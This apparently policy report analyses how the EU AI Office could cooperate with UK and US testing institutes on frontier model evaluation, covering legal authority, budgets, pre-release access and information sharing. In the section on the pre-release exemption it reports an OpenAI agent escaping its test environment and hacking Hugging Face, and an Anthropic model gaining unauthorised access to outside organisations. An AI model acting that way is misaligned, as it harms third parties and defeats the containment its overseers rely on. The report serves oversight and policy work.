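The drafters would start with the verbs, because they affect whether the text is binding. If the two bodies "intend" to do these things, and a sentence rules out legal rights and obligations, the text is almost certainly non-binding and Article 218 does not apply. The Norwegian statement is worded this way. If each side "shall" deliver its results within 30 days, and a clause covers what happens when it doesn't, the text starts to resemble the 1991 competition agreement, even if it is called a memorandum.

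Next they would have to decide who the parties are. If members of the Commission sign for the EU at a summit, the signature would almost certainly count as policymaking, so the Commission would need the Council to approve the finished text. If the Council's lawyers are right, the Commission would also need the Council's permission to start talks. Even with earlier political support, the Council would still have to approve a testing text negotiated under the planned EU-UK digital partnership.

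In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promises to make model evaluation a core area of cooperation in its digital partnerships and dialogues with other countries. The plan shows a prospective partner what the Commission wants, but the Council did not adopt it, so it is no substitute for a Council decision.

Approval need not take very long. In the Swiss case, the Council's request for talks, the whole negotiation and the disputed signature all took place within a year.

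The AI Office could also try an administrative arrangement between departments, which would be quicker. It already has one on AI testing, which Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, signed with the senior official of Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) on 20 November 2024. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), lists joint testing of general-purpose models among the planned activities, along with shared tools and benchmarks, research, and exchanges of information. The EU has therefore already agreed on paper with Singapore to much of what it would want from the UK.

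The European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) names "the Commission services", not the EU, as the party to the arrangement. The Council's lawyers refused to accept this same distinction in 2016. The Singaporean announcement does not mention any Council decision, so it is unclear whether ministers approved the text or the Commission considered it too technical to need approval.

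The arrangement may have been harder to implement than to sign. At the second meeting of their digital partnership council, the EU and Singapore "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" it, according to MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting of the European Union*. The statement mentions no completed joint test, and officials would probably have included one if they had it.

DG CNECT's arrangement with Ofcom is a precedent with the UK. The Commission had already signed similar agreements with the French and Irish media regulators (Munch, 2024, *European Commission and Ofcom sign administrative arrangement*). Ofcom refused to release the text of its arrangement, explaining that disclosure would be likely to harm relations with the Commission (Ofcom, 2026, *Freedom of Information request*), so outsiders cannot see how it deals with the question of authority.

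EU lawmakers could remove the doubt by writing an explicit power into law. The EU's emissions-trading law, in the version on the legal database Lexploria, expressly allows non-binding arrangements with other countries for "administrative and technical coordination". A similar clause on model testing, especially if it named the AI Office, would give officials clearer legal authority than they have now.

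Until then, the Commission should probably use an administrative arrangement for methods and tests on released models, and show the draft to the Council early. If several governments regard the arrangement as policy, the Commission can ask for approval before anyone signs. For a memorandum with the United States, it should ask from the start, because the US government objects to the AI Act itself and at least some member states would want a say in what the Commission offered in return for cooperation.

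### What national security takes out of the Commission's hands

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it, and under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments regard intelligence services and armed forces as central to statehood, and most are reluctant to share their secrets with 26 others.

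The AI Office can still test for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security, so the Office may examine whether a model helps people write malware or design pathogens. It does this as a market regulator, to decide whether the provider has done enough to reduce the risk of a model sold in Europe.

The Commission cannot promise a foreign partner the help of a member state's intelligence service, or classified information that belongs to a national government. It has no general authority over military testing, and the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Treaty also excludes the common foreign and security policy from the Commission's role in representing the EU abroad. A memorandum that covered that policy would require a different negotiation involving the High Representative,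 the EU's foreign policy chief.

A single test can easily involve both kinds of work. Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model can break into software that controls a power grid. If the developer's contract allowed it, UK AISI could share that finding with the AI Office, which could demand better safeguards. Britain might also know which hostile group was already trying such attacks. It would more naturally share that with the French or German security services, and the AI Office might never hear of it.

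This limits what the EU can offer the United States in particular. CAISI's evaluations of national-security risks are unclassified, so US officials have plenty to discuss with the EU, but they have to take questions that depend on intelligence to member states' governments.

### Which member states can test

France comes closest to having an institute on the British model. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed seven jurisdictions with similar bodies, and France was the only member state among them, with what they called its AI Evaluation Center. Early in 2025 the French government set up INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. It links four existing organisations instead of building a new laboratory: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. A foreign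 partner can therefore find both security specialists and professional product testers within INESIA.

Germany and Spain have relevant agencies, but AI safety testing is not their main job. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) studies attacks on AI systems and publishes guidance on defending them. Spain created an agency, AESIA, in 2023 to oversee AI systems. AESIA is an enforcement body, so it is more like the AI Office than UK AISI.

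Other member states also have to name authorities to enforce the AI Act. These authorities mostly check AI products and their uses, such as software for sorting job applications, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Having such authorities is therefore little evidence that a country can test a frontier model. In its Action Plan, the European Commission calls the member states' evaluation know-how "emerging" and acknowledges that most leading bodies that independently test models before release are outside the EU.

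France and the EU both take part in the Network because they contribute different things. The AI Office knows the AI Act and is responsible for the whole European market. INESIA has laboratories and, through ANSSI, a connection to national security work that the Commission lacks. The Network is a forum for testing bodies and creates no treaty obligations, so France and the EU can both take part without settling which of them speaks for French territory. In May 2024, France, Germany and Italy all endorsed the Seoul statement that led to the Network, but only France took a seat of its own.

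### One representative, a group or 27 channels

If the AI Office were the EU's only representative, the United Kingdom and the United States would have one contact and receive one EU position. Small member states would have the same access to test results as large ones. But every discussion would go through a regulator, and national-security work would still have to be done elsewhere.

Separate national channels solve the security problem, but UK AISI would have to explain the same test to several governments, and would soon prefer the two or three with something to offer in return. Member states also owe the EU a duty of sincere cooperation, so a government may run its own research partnership but should not use it to undercut a position the EU has already taken.

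A coordinated group looks better than the AI Office or the national institutes acting alone. The AI Office would negotiate the arrangement and manage the schedule, and national institutes would do specific parts of the work. For a joint exercise on hacking, the AI Office might agree the plan with UK AISI, INESIA might run the tests, and a Spanish university might check whether the safeguards hold in Spanish. Classified matters would stay in national channels, with one official in each country responsible for telling the AI Office what can be safely shared.

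The Commission has a template for agreements with national bodies inside the EU. The European Commission and Arcom's *Administrative Arrangement* (2023) links DG CNECT with France's audiovisual and digital regulator for work on the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office could sign something similar with INESIA and any other national institute that wants to join. The Swiss judgment would not prevent this, because it concerns agreements with countries outside the EU.

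There is some political support for closer cooperation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen has called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more. Hungary prefers a more centralised approach. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that it has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

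If the AI Office has to consult every member state before replying to UK AISI, UK AISI will bypass the group and contact France directly. The arrangement should therefore let the AI Office and two or three willing institutes start an exercise without waiting for the rest.

### Staff and money

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people at the end of July 2026, days before the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk cites a September New York Times report that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

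CAISSI receives $10 million a year. According to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026, this is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would put UK AISI's at around $80 million.

| Body | 2024, from Araujo and colleagues | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | €46.5 million in set-up funding for the whole Office | About 40 people in the AI safety unit |
| CAISSI | $10 million for 2024/25; about a dozen staff | $10 million a year |
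| UK AISI | £100 million until 2030; dozens of researchers | Roughly $80 million a year |

The European figures do not show how much the EU spends on testing. The €46.5 million was for setting up an office that also supervises much of the rest of the AI Act, and the headcount does not indicate how much computing time the evaluators can buy. The comparison between the American and British bodies is more reliable. The American allocation has stayed at $10 million while models have become far more capable, and the UK now spends more in two years than it originally set aside for the period to 2030.

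CAISI has a small budget but still gets models, because the leading developers are American and have agreements with it. Its more immediate weakness as a partner may be its leadership, since European officials who want a lasting understanding with it do not know who will be running it when the work begins. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, ABC News reported, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director.

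The AI Office has little staff time for joint testing. Its 40 or so specialists also have to read providers' safety documents, prepare requests for information and support any case that might end in a fine. If a joint exercise occupied five of them for two months, an eighth of the unit would be unavailable for enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has already said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's summary of his remarks. Managers under that kind of pressure will tend to postpone a voluntary test with a foreign institute.

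UK AISI has much more money than the AI Office and could do most of the work in a joint exercise. But the AI Office would learn less from watching than from testing, and it would have little to offer when the UK next chose a partner. The AI Office therefore needs more evaluators, or an outside body that can do some of the testing.

### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The Commission has chosen to build an outside body. In the Action Plan of 7 July 2026, it promised a dedicated call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models that must include cybersecurity", which it expects to be operational in 2027.

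Its evaluators would test what models can do and whether the developers' safeguards work. Developers could use it as a European third-party evaluator when they follow the Code of Practice, the voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The Commission also wants it to warn early of risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and to build on what member states already know.

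The capacity would have no power to certify a model. The European Commission says the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, the EU's term for an organisation that formally checks products against legal requirements, and will support compliance only through its evaluations. The AI Office would still decide whether a provider had broken the law. The AI Office is also working on criteria for independent evaluators, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on those criteria, planned for July.

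The same Action Plan includes a secure testing platform, which is separate from the evaluation capacity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to develop it by the end of 2026. Hospitals, energy companies and public authorities could use it to test whether an AI model helps them defend their systems. They would arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The platform is not meant for assessing a model's compliance with the AI Act, so finishing it on time would do little for a testing partnership with UK AISI.

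The evaluation capacity could have an advantage over the AI Office as a partner because it would test models without imposing fines. But the Code of Practice requires providers to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluations along with their own report on the model, so a developer worried about the regulator would know that it could still see the results.

The Commission announced the call in July but did not give an opening date, a budget or a host in the Action Plan, and the body is not due to operate before 2027. The winner might be a single laboratory or a consortium of national institutes and universities. A consortium could bring INESIA and its counterparts into joint work without a new EU agency, but it would need one director with the authority to approve a test.

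A start in 2027 also looks optimistic. The organisers have to choose a winner, hire evaluators who could earn far more at AI companies, build secure computing facilities and persuade developers to hand over unreleased models. The new body may do little more than test public models in its first year.

The Commission can use the terms of the call to make international work easier. It could require bidders to set aside staff for joint exercises, use test formats that the Network's members can run, and plan for secondments to and from UK AISI. It could also state who may sign technical arrangements on the new body's behalf and when a draft must go to the Council.

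## Getting access to models before release

The EU's planned evaluators will need unreleased models to test, and most of the models they would want belong to American companies. UK AISI gets such models by asking the developers. The US government also asks, under a presidential order designed to let it see some models before any other outside partner. The AI Office has stronger powers than either, because it can demand a model by law and fine a developer that refuses, but in most cases it can do this only after the model is on the European market.

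### The British route

The leading companies have generally agreed to let UK AISI test their models. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute usually tests them before public release.

The developer decides which version of the model to hand over, when and for how long, and whether the testers may switch off its safeguards to see what it can do without them.

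An EU body could use the same route now. The AI Act doesn't stop developers from voluntarily giving an unreleased model to the AI Office, to France's INESIA, or to the EU evaluation capacity once it exists. Persuading developers would be difficult, though, because the AI Office can fine them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about defending American computer systems against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 sets out a three-step process for access to new models.

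First, federal agencies develop a classified set of tests, or benchmark, that measures how good a model is at hacking. They had 60 days to do this, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the deadline at 1 August. Second, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model's score makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development.

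Third, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first of these partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government and the developer choose the partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

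This is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a licence or any other compulsory approval for new models. Companies still have reasons to take part, because the same government buys their products and can create difficulties for them in other ways. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

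A European testing body could in principle be a trusted partner, since the order does not limit partners to Americans. But the order does not mention allied governments or their institutes, and an American hospital network or bank more clearly fits its stated purposes. Because the US government helps choose the partners, a developer would probably have to consult it before including the AI Office.

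The Commerce Department's testing centre, the American body that the AI Office knows best, does not control this process. The order gives the designation to the NSA's director, and the department, through the head of NIST, is only one of several bodies consulted. The centre may still see the same models early under its own agreements with developers, but a good relationship with it would not by itself get the EU onto a list of partners. European evaluators also cannot check whether a model should be covered, because the benchmark is secret.

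The order is narrower than the administration's practice. Its designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model mainly dangerous in biology could fall outside it. Yet by 18 July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A European negotiator who relied on the text alone would underestimate the White House's influence.

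### The EU's powers under Articles 91 and 92

When the Commission uses its AI Act powers over general-purpose models, it normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the provider must keep under the Act, and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the provider informally first.

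Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so on either of two grounds:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from one of the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

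The second ground is better suited to safety testing because the AI Office does not have to exhaust its requests for documents first. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and must include the relevant facts and its reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission's decision on access to specify the technical means, conditions and time limit. The decision may also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. Access can be through an application programming interface (API), the connection software developers use to send requests to a model. It can also extend to the source code, the servers that run the model, and the model's weights, the numbers that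 training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, or more.

It can even require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This matters because a developer that could read the test questions could train its next model to pass the tests. A tester who depends on a developer's goodwill would find it hard to insist on this.

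The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. Any outside evaluator that tests models under agreements with developers would have to explain those agreements. The rule makes it harder to use the most experienced evaluators, perhaps including UK AISI, for a formal EU evaluation, though it does not automatically exclude them.

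The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the procedural rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 percent of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

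In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests an infringement. This is the closest the EU comes to a power over release, but the Commission is unlikely to have much evidence about a model that nobody in the EU has tested.

### The exemption for testing before release

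Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act, as amended in July, applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, because lawmakers wanted companies and universities to experiment without regulatory supervision. As a result, the AI Office generally cannot use Article 92 to examine a model in the weeks before launch, when UK AISI does much of its most useful work.

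Some descriptions of the law obscure this. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is too broad. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly says that advanced models must be evaluated before they are placed on the EU market, but this duty falls on the provider. The provider can meet it with its own tests and those of outside evaluators it chooses, without giving the AI Office a copy of the unreleased model.

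A model is legally on the EU market once a company supplies it commercially for use there, even free of charge and without a public launch. If a developer gave a restricted model to a few European banks under a trusted-access programme, the AI Office would have a good case that its powers had begun. If it supplied only American organisations, those powers probably would not have begun.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over where the exemption ends. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*,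 2026, cited in Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

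Scannell's reading of the text seems better. The Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which is different from breaking into a company that does business there. Article 2(8) does exclude tests "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and the agent's break-in at Hugging Face was unplanned.

The Commission has a more modest argument that may be enough for its purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, and the Act obliges them to manage the risks of those models and keep them secure. To check whether a company meets those duties, the AI Office can reasonably ask how it contains its models. The requests look consistent with this argument. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first ones had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic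 was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law, and a court may not rule on the exemption for years. Even a complete victory for the Commission would do little for pre-release testing. It would let the AI Office investigate a model after an escape had caused harm, but would not entitle it to a copy of every new model two weeks before launch.

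| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with developers | Executive Order 14409 and agreements with developers | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| Earliest access | Before release, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, for covered models | Generally once the model is on the EU market |
| Depth of access | Whatever the developer accepts | Whatever the developer accepts | Up to source code, weights and servers |
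| If the developer refuses | No legal remedy | No legal remedy under the order | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The first sign that UK AISI was losing its early access came at the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards in those fields and was available only to vetted users. Anthropic's safety report on the two, *System Card* (2026), describes their overall hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released.

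UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026). Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

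The British government's institute had not received the new model, but METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether the model could speed up AI research. Its findings agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of that risk.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

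A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had previously allowed British testing before release, since UK AISI had been included in such testing of Anthropic's earlier models. The change in September may have happened because the American review took longer than the time left before launch, or because officials began to insist on finishing it before anyone else started. The public reports do not show which.

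The request followed the sequence in Executive Order 14409, with the American government first and trusted partners afterwards. Like the order's framework, it was voluntary. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. Reuters, in The Straits Times, interpreted this as a softer American position on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for the UK and reported that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation.

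The reversal removed an objection but did not oblige any company to share anything. The reports did not explain why the administration had changed its mind, or whether the US would still insist on finishing its own review first. UK AISI may have regained permission to test, but with less time than before.

### The EU's place in the queue

The United Kingdom had to wait, even though it had about as strong a claim to early access as any foreign country could have. It had an agreement with the US institute, working relationships with both developers and, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The EU has no equivalent agreement with the United States, and its testing body also enforces a law that the US government dislikes. If officials in Washington decide who tests American models next, the EU should expect to get access after the UK, if at all.

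How much that matters depends on the schedule. In a hypothetical timeline, the US government receives a model on day 0 and reviews it for 30 days, the maximum in Executive Order 14409. On day 30, the developer gives the model to trusted partners, including UK AISI. The public gets it 14 days later, on day 44.

If an EU tester starts alongside the UK on day 30, it has all 14 days. If it has to wait until the UK has finished, its time is 14 days minus the length of the British test:

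| Invented arrangement | EU test starts | Days left before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Alongside the UK | Day 30 | 14 |
| After a 7-day UK test | Day 37 | 7 |
| After a 10-day UK test | Day 40 | 4 |
| After a 14-day UK test | Day 44 | 0 |
| Under Article 92, after launch in the EU | Day 44 at the earliest | 0 |

In practice, testers would have less time than this because they need to set up accounts, connect their tools and check that the model works properly with them. If that takes three days, a tester working alongside the UK has 11 days left, and one that follows a 10-day British test has one day. The second tester could run some automated questions in that day, but it could not find out how well the model hacks when skilled people spend a week trying to get its best performance. The developer would also have no time to fix anything the EU found.

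Delays in the American review would leave less time for the testers who come after it, because a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to cut the time for outside testing than to postpone a launch. If the review ran a week over and the developer kept its launch date, the UK and an EU tester working in parallel would have seven days each. If the EU tester had to wait for the UK to finish a seven-day test, it would have no time left before the launch.

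The EU seldom has a technical reason to wait until the UK has finished testing a model. Both teams can use it through an API at the same time, as thousands of customers do after launch. Parallel testing takes some of the developer's computing power and staff time, since its engineers have to answer two sets of questions. The teams could reduce both by agreeing in advance who covers which risk. A developer or government that insists on testing in turn is more likely to be worried about secrets leaking than about technical limits.

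The EU should therefore negotiate over the start date before anything else. A promise of "pre-release access" could mean two weeks of access or none. A promise of access on the same day as other foreign testers, for at least ten working days, would be much harder to keep in name only. In the invented timeline, ten working days is exactly the time between partner access and launch.

### What access EU bodies have had

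The EU has been offered access to at least one restricted model. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June 2026. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so the offer could have indirectly helped the regulator. It is not publicly known whether ENISA accepted, how long any access lasted, or whether it covered more than using the model to look for weaknesses in software.

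A cybersecurity agency that receives a model to help it defend networks is a specially approved customer. It learns whether the model is good at finding bugs, but it may have no right to test the safeguards, publish scores or tell the developer to delay a launch. Evaluators need broader permissions, and usually a version of the model with some safeguards removed.

An offer of access can also lapse when a new model comes out or the US government objects. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, it was initially limited to American organisations, which excluded both ENISA and UK AISI. No public report shows that the AI Office has tested an American frontier model before its release.

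Once Mythos 5.1 was released, the AI Office did have a legal argument for access to it. Fable 5.1 was the same underlying model and was on general release, so if Anthropic sold Fable in the EU, the Office could argue that the model was on the EU market. It could then request the deep access that the implementing regulation allows, including access to a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic might reply that Mythos was a separate product available only in the United States, but the Office would have a reasonable chance of winning that argument. The same situation will arise whenever a company sells a safeguarded version of a model to the public and keeps a less restricted one for selected users.

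### The planned blueprint for structured access

"Structured access" means that a developer releases a model in stages or only to approved users, to limit misuse. In its Action Plan of July 2026, the European Commission complained that companies and foreign authorities decide who gets access and when without explaining their criteria, and that European hospitals, energy companies and public authorities may get useful defensive tools late as a result. It promised to write a European blueprint for structured access with ENISA by the end of the year.

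The blueprint is meant to describe which kinds of organisation should qualify, how to identify them and what security they need. It should also include a way for developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and for European organisations that have received a model to share what they have learned. It will also cover what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The Commission wrote this two months before the White House made its request about UK AISI, which is the sort of event the Commission had in mind.

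By early December the Commission did not appear to have published the blueprint, although its own deadline had not yet passed.

Publishing the blueprint would help less with safety testing than its name suggests. It will be guidance and will impose no new obligations on developers. It covers access to models for cybersecurity, so it may help an electricity company get access to Mythos without giving the AI Office a copy to test before launch. It also cannot bind the US government. If American officials ask a company to hold a model back, European guidance is unlikely to change the company's response.

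It could still help a testing partnership plan ahead. If developers agree to tell the EU about planned access programmes early, the AI Office and its partners will know when a powerful model is coming. They could then reserve staff and computing time, and ask for a place in the testing before the schedule is full. The Commission could strengthen it by naming evaluators among the organisations that qualify, with the wider permissions they need.

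### How the EU could get models earlier

Voluntary agreements with developers are the EU's most realistic way to get access to unreleased models, despite its legal powers. The EU evaluation capacity could sign them from 2027, and INESIA might be able to do so sooner. Each agreement should specify when testing starts relative to other foreign testers, the minimum length of the test and the version of the model. It would also need to set out what the evaluators may tell the AI Office, since a developer will want to know that before sharing anything.

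Developers have some reason to agree to testing before release. The Code of Practice calls for providers to use qualified outside evaluators, so a test by a European body could help a company meet a commitment it has already made. A company can also fix a problem privately if it finds it before launch, but may face a formal order and a fine if the AI Office finds it afterwards under Article 92.

The AI Office should not overuse this advantage. If it treats every refusal to share an unreleased model as grounds for an investigation, companies will stop regarding the arrangement as voluntary and may launch in Europe later than elsewhere. Europeans would then wait longer for the model but still be exposed to people abroad who misuse it.

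British support would help. The UK would lose little by asking developers to include a European evaluator on the same day, although British officials may be wary of irritating Washington.

The AI Office can meanwhile prepare for day 44 by drafting its access decisions, agreeing technical requirements with the main providers and having evaluators ready when a model goes on sale. Testing in the first week after launch is too late to stop a dangerous release, but the Office could still get safeguards tightened before many people had learned how to get around them. It does not need permission from the US or the UK to do so.

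## Deciding what information can be shared

The AI Office could learn about an unreleased model without having access to it if UK AISI tested the model and shared its findings. But a single test file may contain UK AISI's scoring method, a developer's trade secrets and a warning from British intelligence. Each has a different owner, so UK officials would have to separate them before sending any of the file to the AI Office.

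### Seven kinds of testing information

| Kind | Who controls it | Harm if it leaks | What a partner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods | The institute that wrote them | Usually little | Tests that others can compare and repeat |
| Test software | The institute, or anybody if it is open source | Usually little | Months of engineering time |
| Test questions | The institute or the company that wrote them | Developers can train on them | A ready-made test |
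| Results for a named model | The institute, within its contract with the developer | Rivals learn about an unreleased product | Early warning |
| Safeguard weaknesses | The institute, within its contract with the developer | Attackers can use them at once | A chance to look for the same flaw in other models |
| Trade secrets, such as model weights | The developer | Theft of the product | Little that most safety tests need |
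| Classified findings | The government that classified them | Exposure of intelligence sources or weak defences | Knowledge of real attackers |

Testing methods and software can be shared without a new agreement. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so the AI Office can download it. CAISSI still consults the public on methods, most recently with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The most useful British material for the AI Office may be UK AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Thurnherr and colleagues think this work could also help developers show that they comply with the AI Act.

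Test questions become less useful as they spread, because once a developer has trained a model on them, a high score may only show that the model has memorized the answers. Questions about chemistry or biology can also contain dangerous details. Ownership can complicate sharing too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale published in October. If a company wrote similar questions for an institute and kept them private, the institute might need the company's permission to share them.

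Results for a named model are most sensitive before launch, when rivals could learn from them what is coming. Some become public anyway, as in December, when Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) gave the main result in its headline.

Safeguard weaknesses are the most awkward information to share. A trick that gets one model to answer forbidden requests may also work on other companies' models, so the AI Office would have good reason to want it, but a leak could do damage well beyond the model that UK AISI tested.

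### The 2025 proposal

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) discusses information sharing in the wider Network. It starts from the advantage that the two institutes have over the other members. Both work in countries with frontier developers, and UK AISI also has more testing experience than most members.

The paper argues that sharing information serves the two institutes' own interests. If institutes agree on standards, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness also makes other governments more willing to cooperate later, and better-informed partners can take on some of the research.

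However, a company may stop volunteering confidential information if recipients pass it on, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Leaked instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would help a criminal as much as an evaluator. Even a test result without these instructions can show a hostile group which line of research is worth pursuing.

Thurnherr's proposal comes down to two questions. Could the information include a company's proprietary material? Could it advance AI capabilities or damage national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. Applied to actual material, this produces three groups, with the paper's own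 names:

- **"No Brainers":** evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **"Gray Area":** early research, detailed testing methods, forecasts of risks and capabilities, and test results that the institutes share after a model's release.
- **"High Trust":** test results before release, access to unreleased models, developers' proprietary information, and reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies.

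A pre-release result therefore moves from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" on launch day. This is a sensible way to protect developers, but it does little to help the EU, which has its own legal powers after launch and most needs outside information before then. An EU-UK arrangement would have to rely on the exception for trusted allies.

Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and acknowledges that its categories are broad. For example, one test result can be far more sensitive than another. Thurnherr also warns that institutes that share everything may repeat one another's mistakes, so some duplication is useful.

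### Whether the proposal survives classified benchmarks

Thurnherr's share-by-default group includes standards for which models to test and how. The United States has since made much of this secret for tests of hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and thresholds under Executive Order 14409 are classified. The framework for working with developers is unclassified, but the White House had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the order, agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The think tank IAPS points out that this leaves open how much the public will learn about the criteria.

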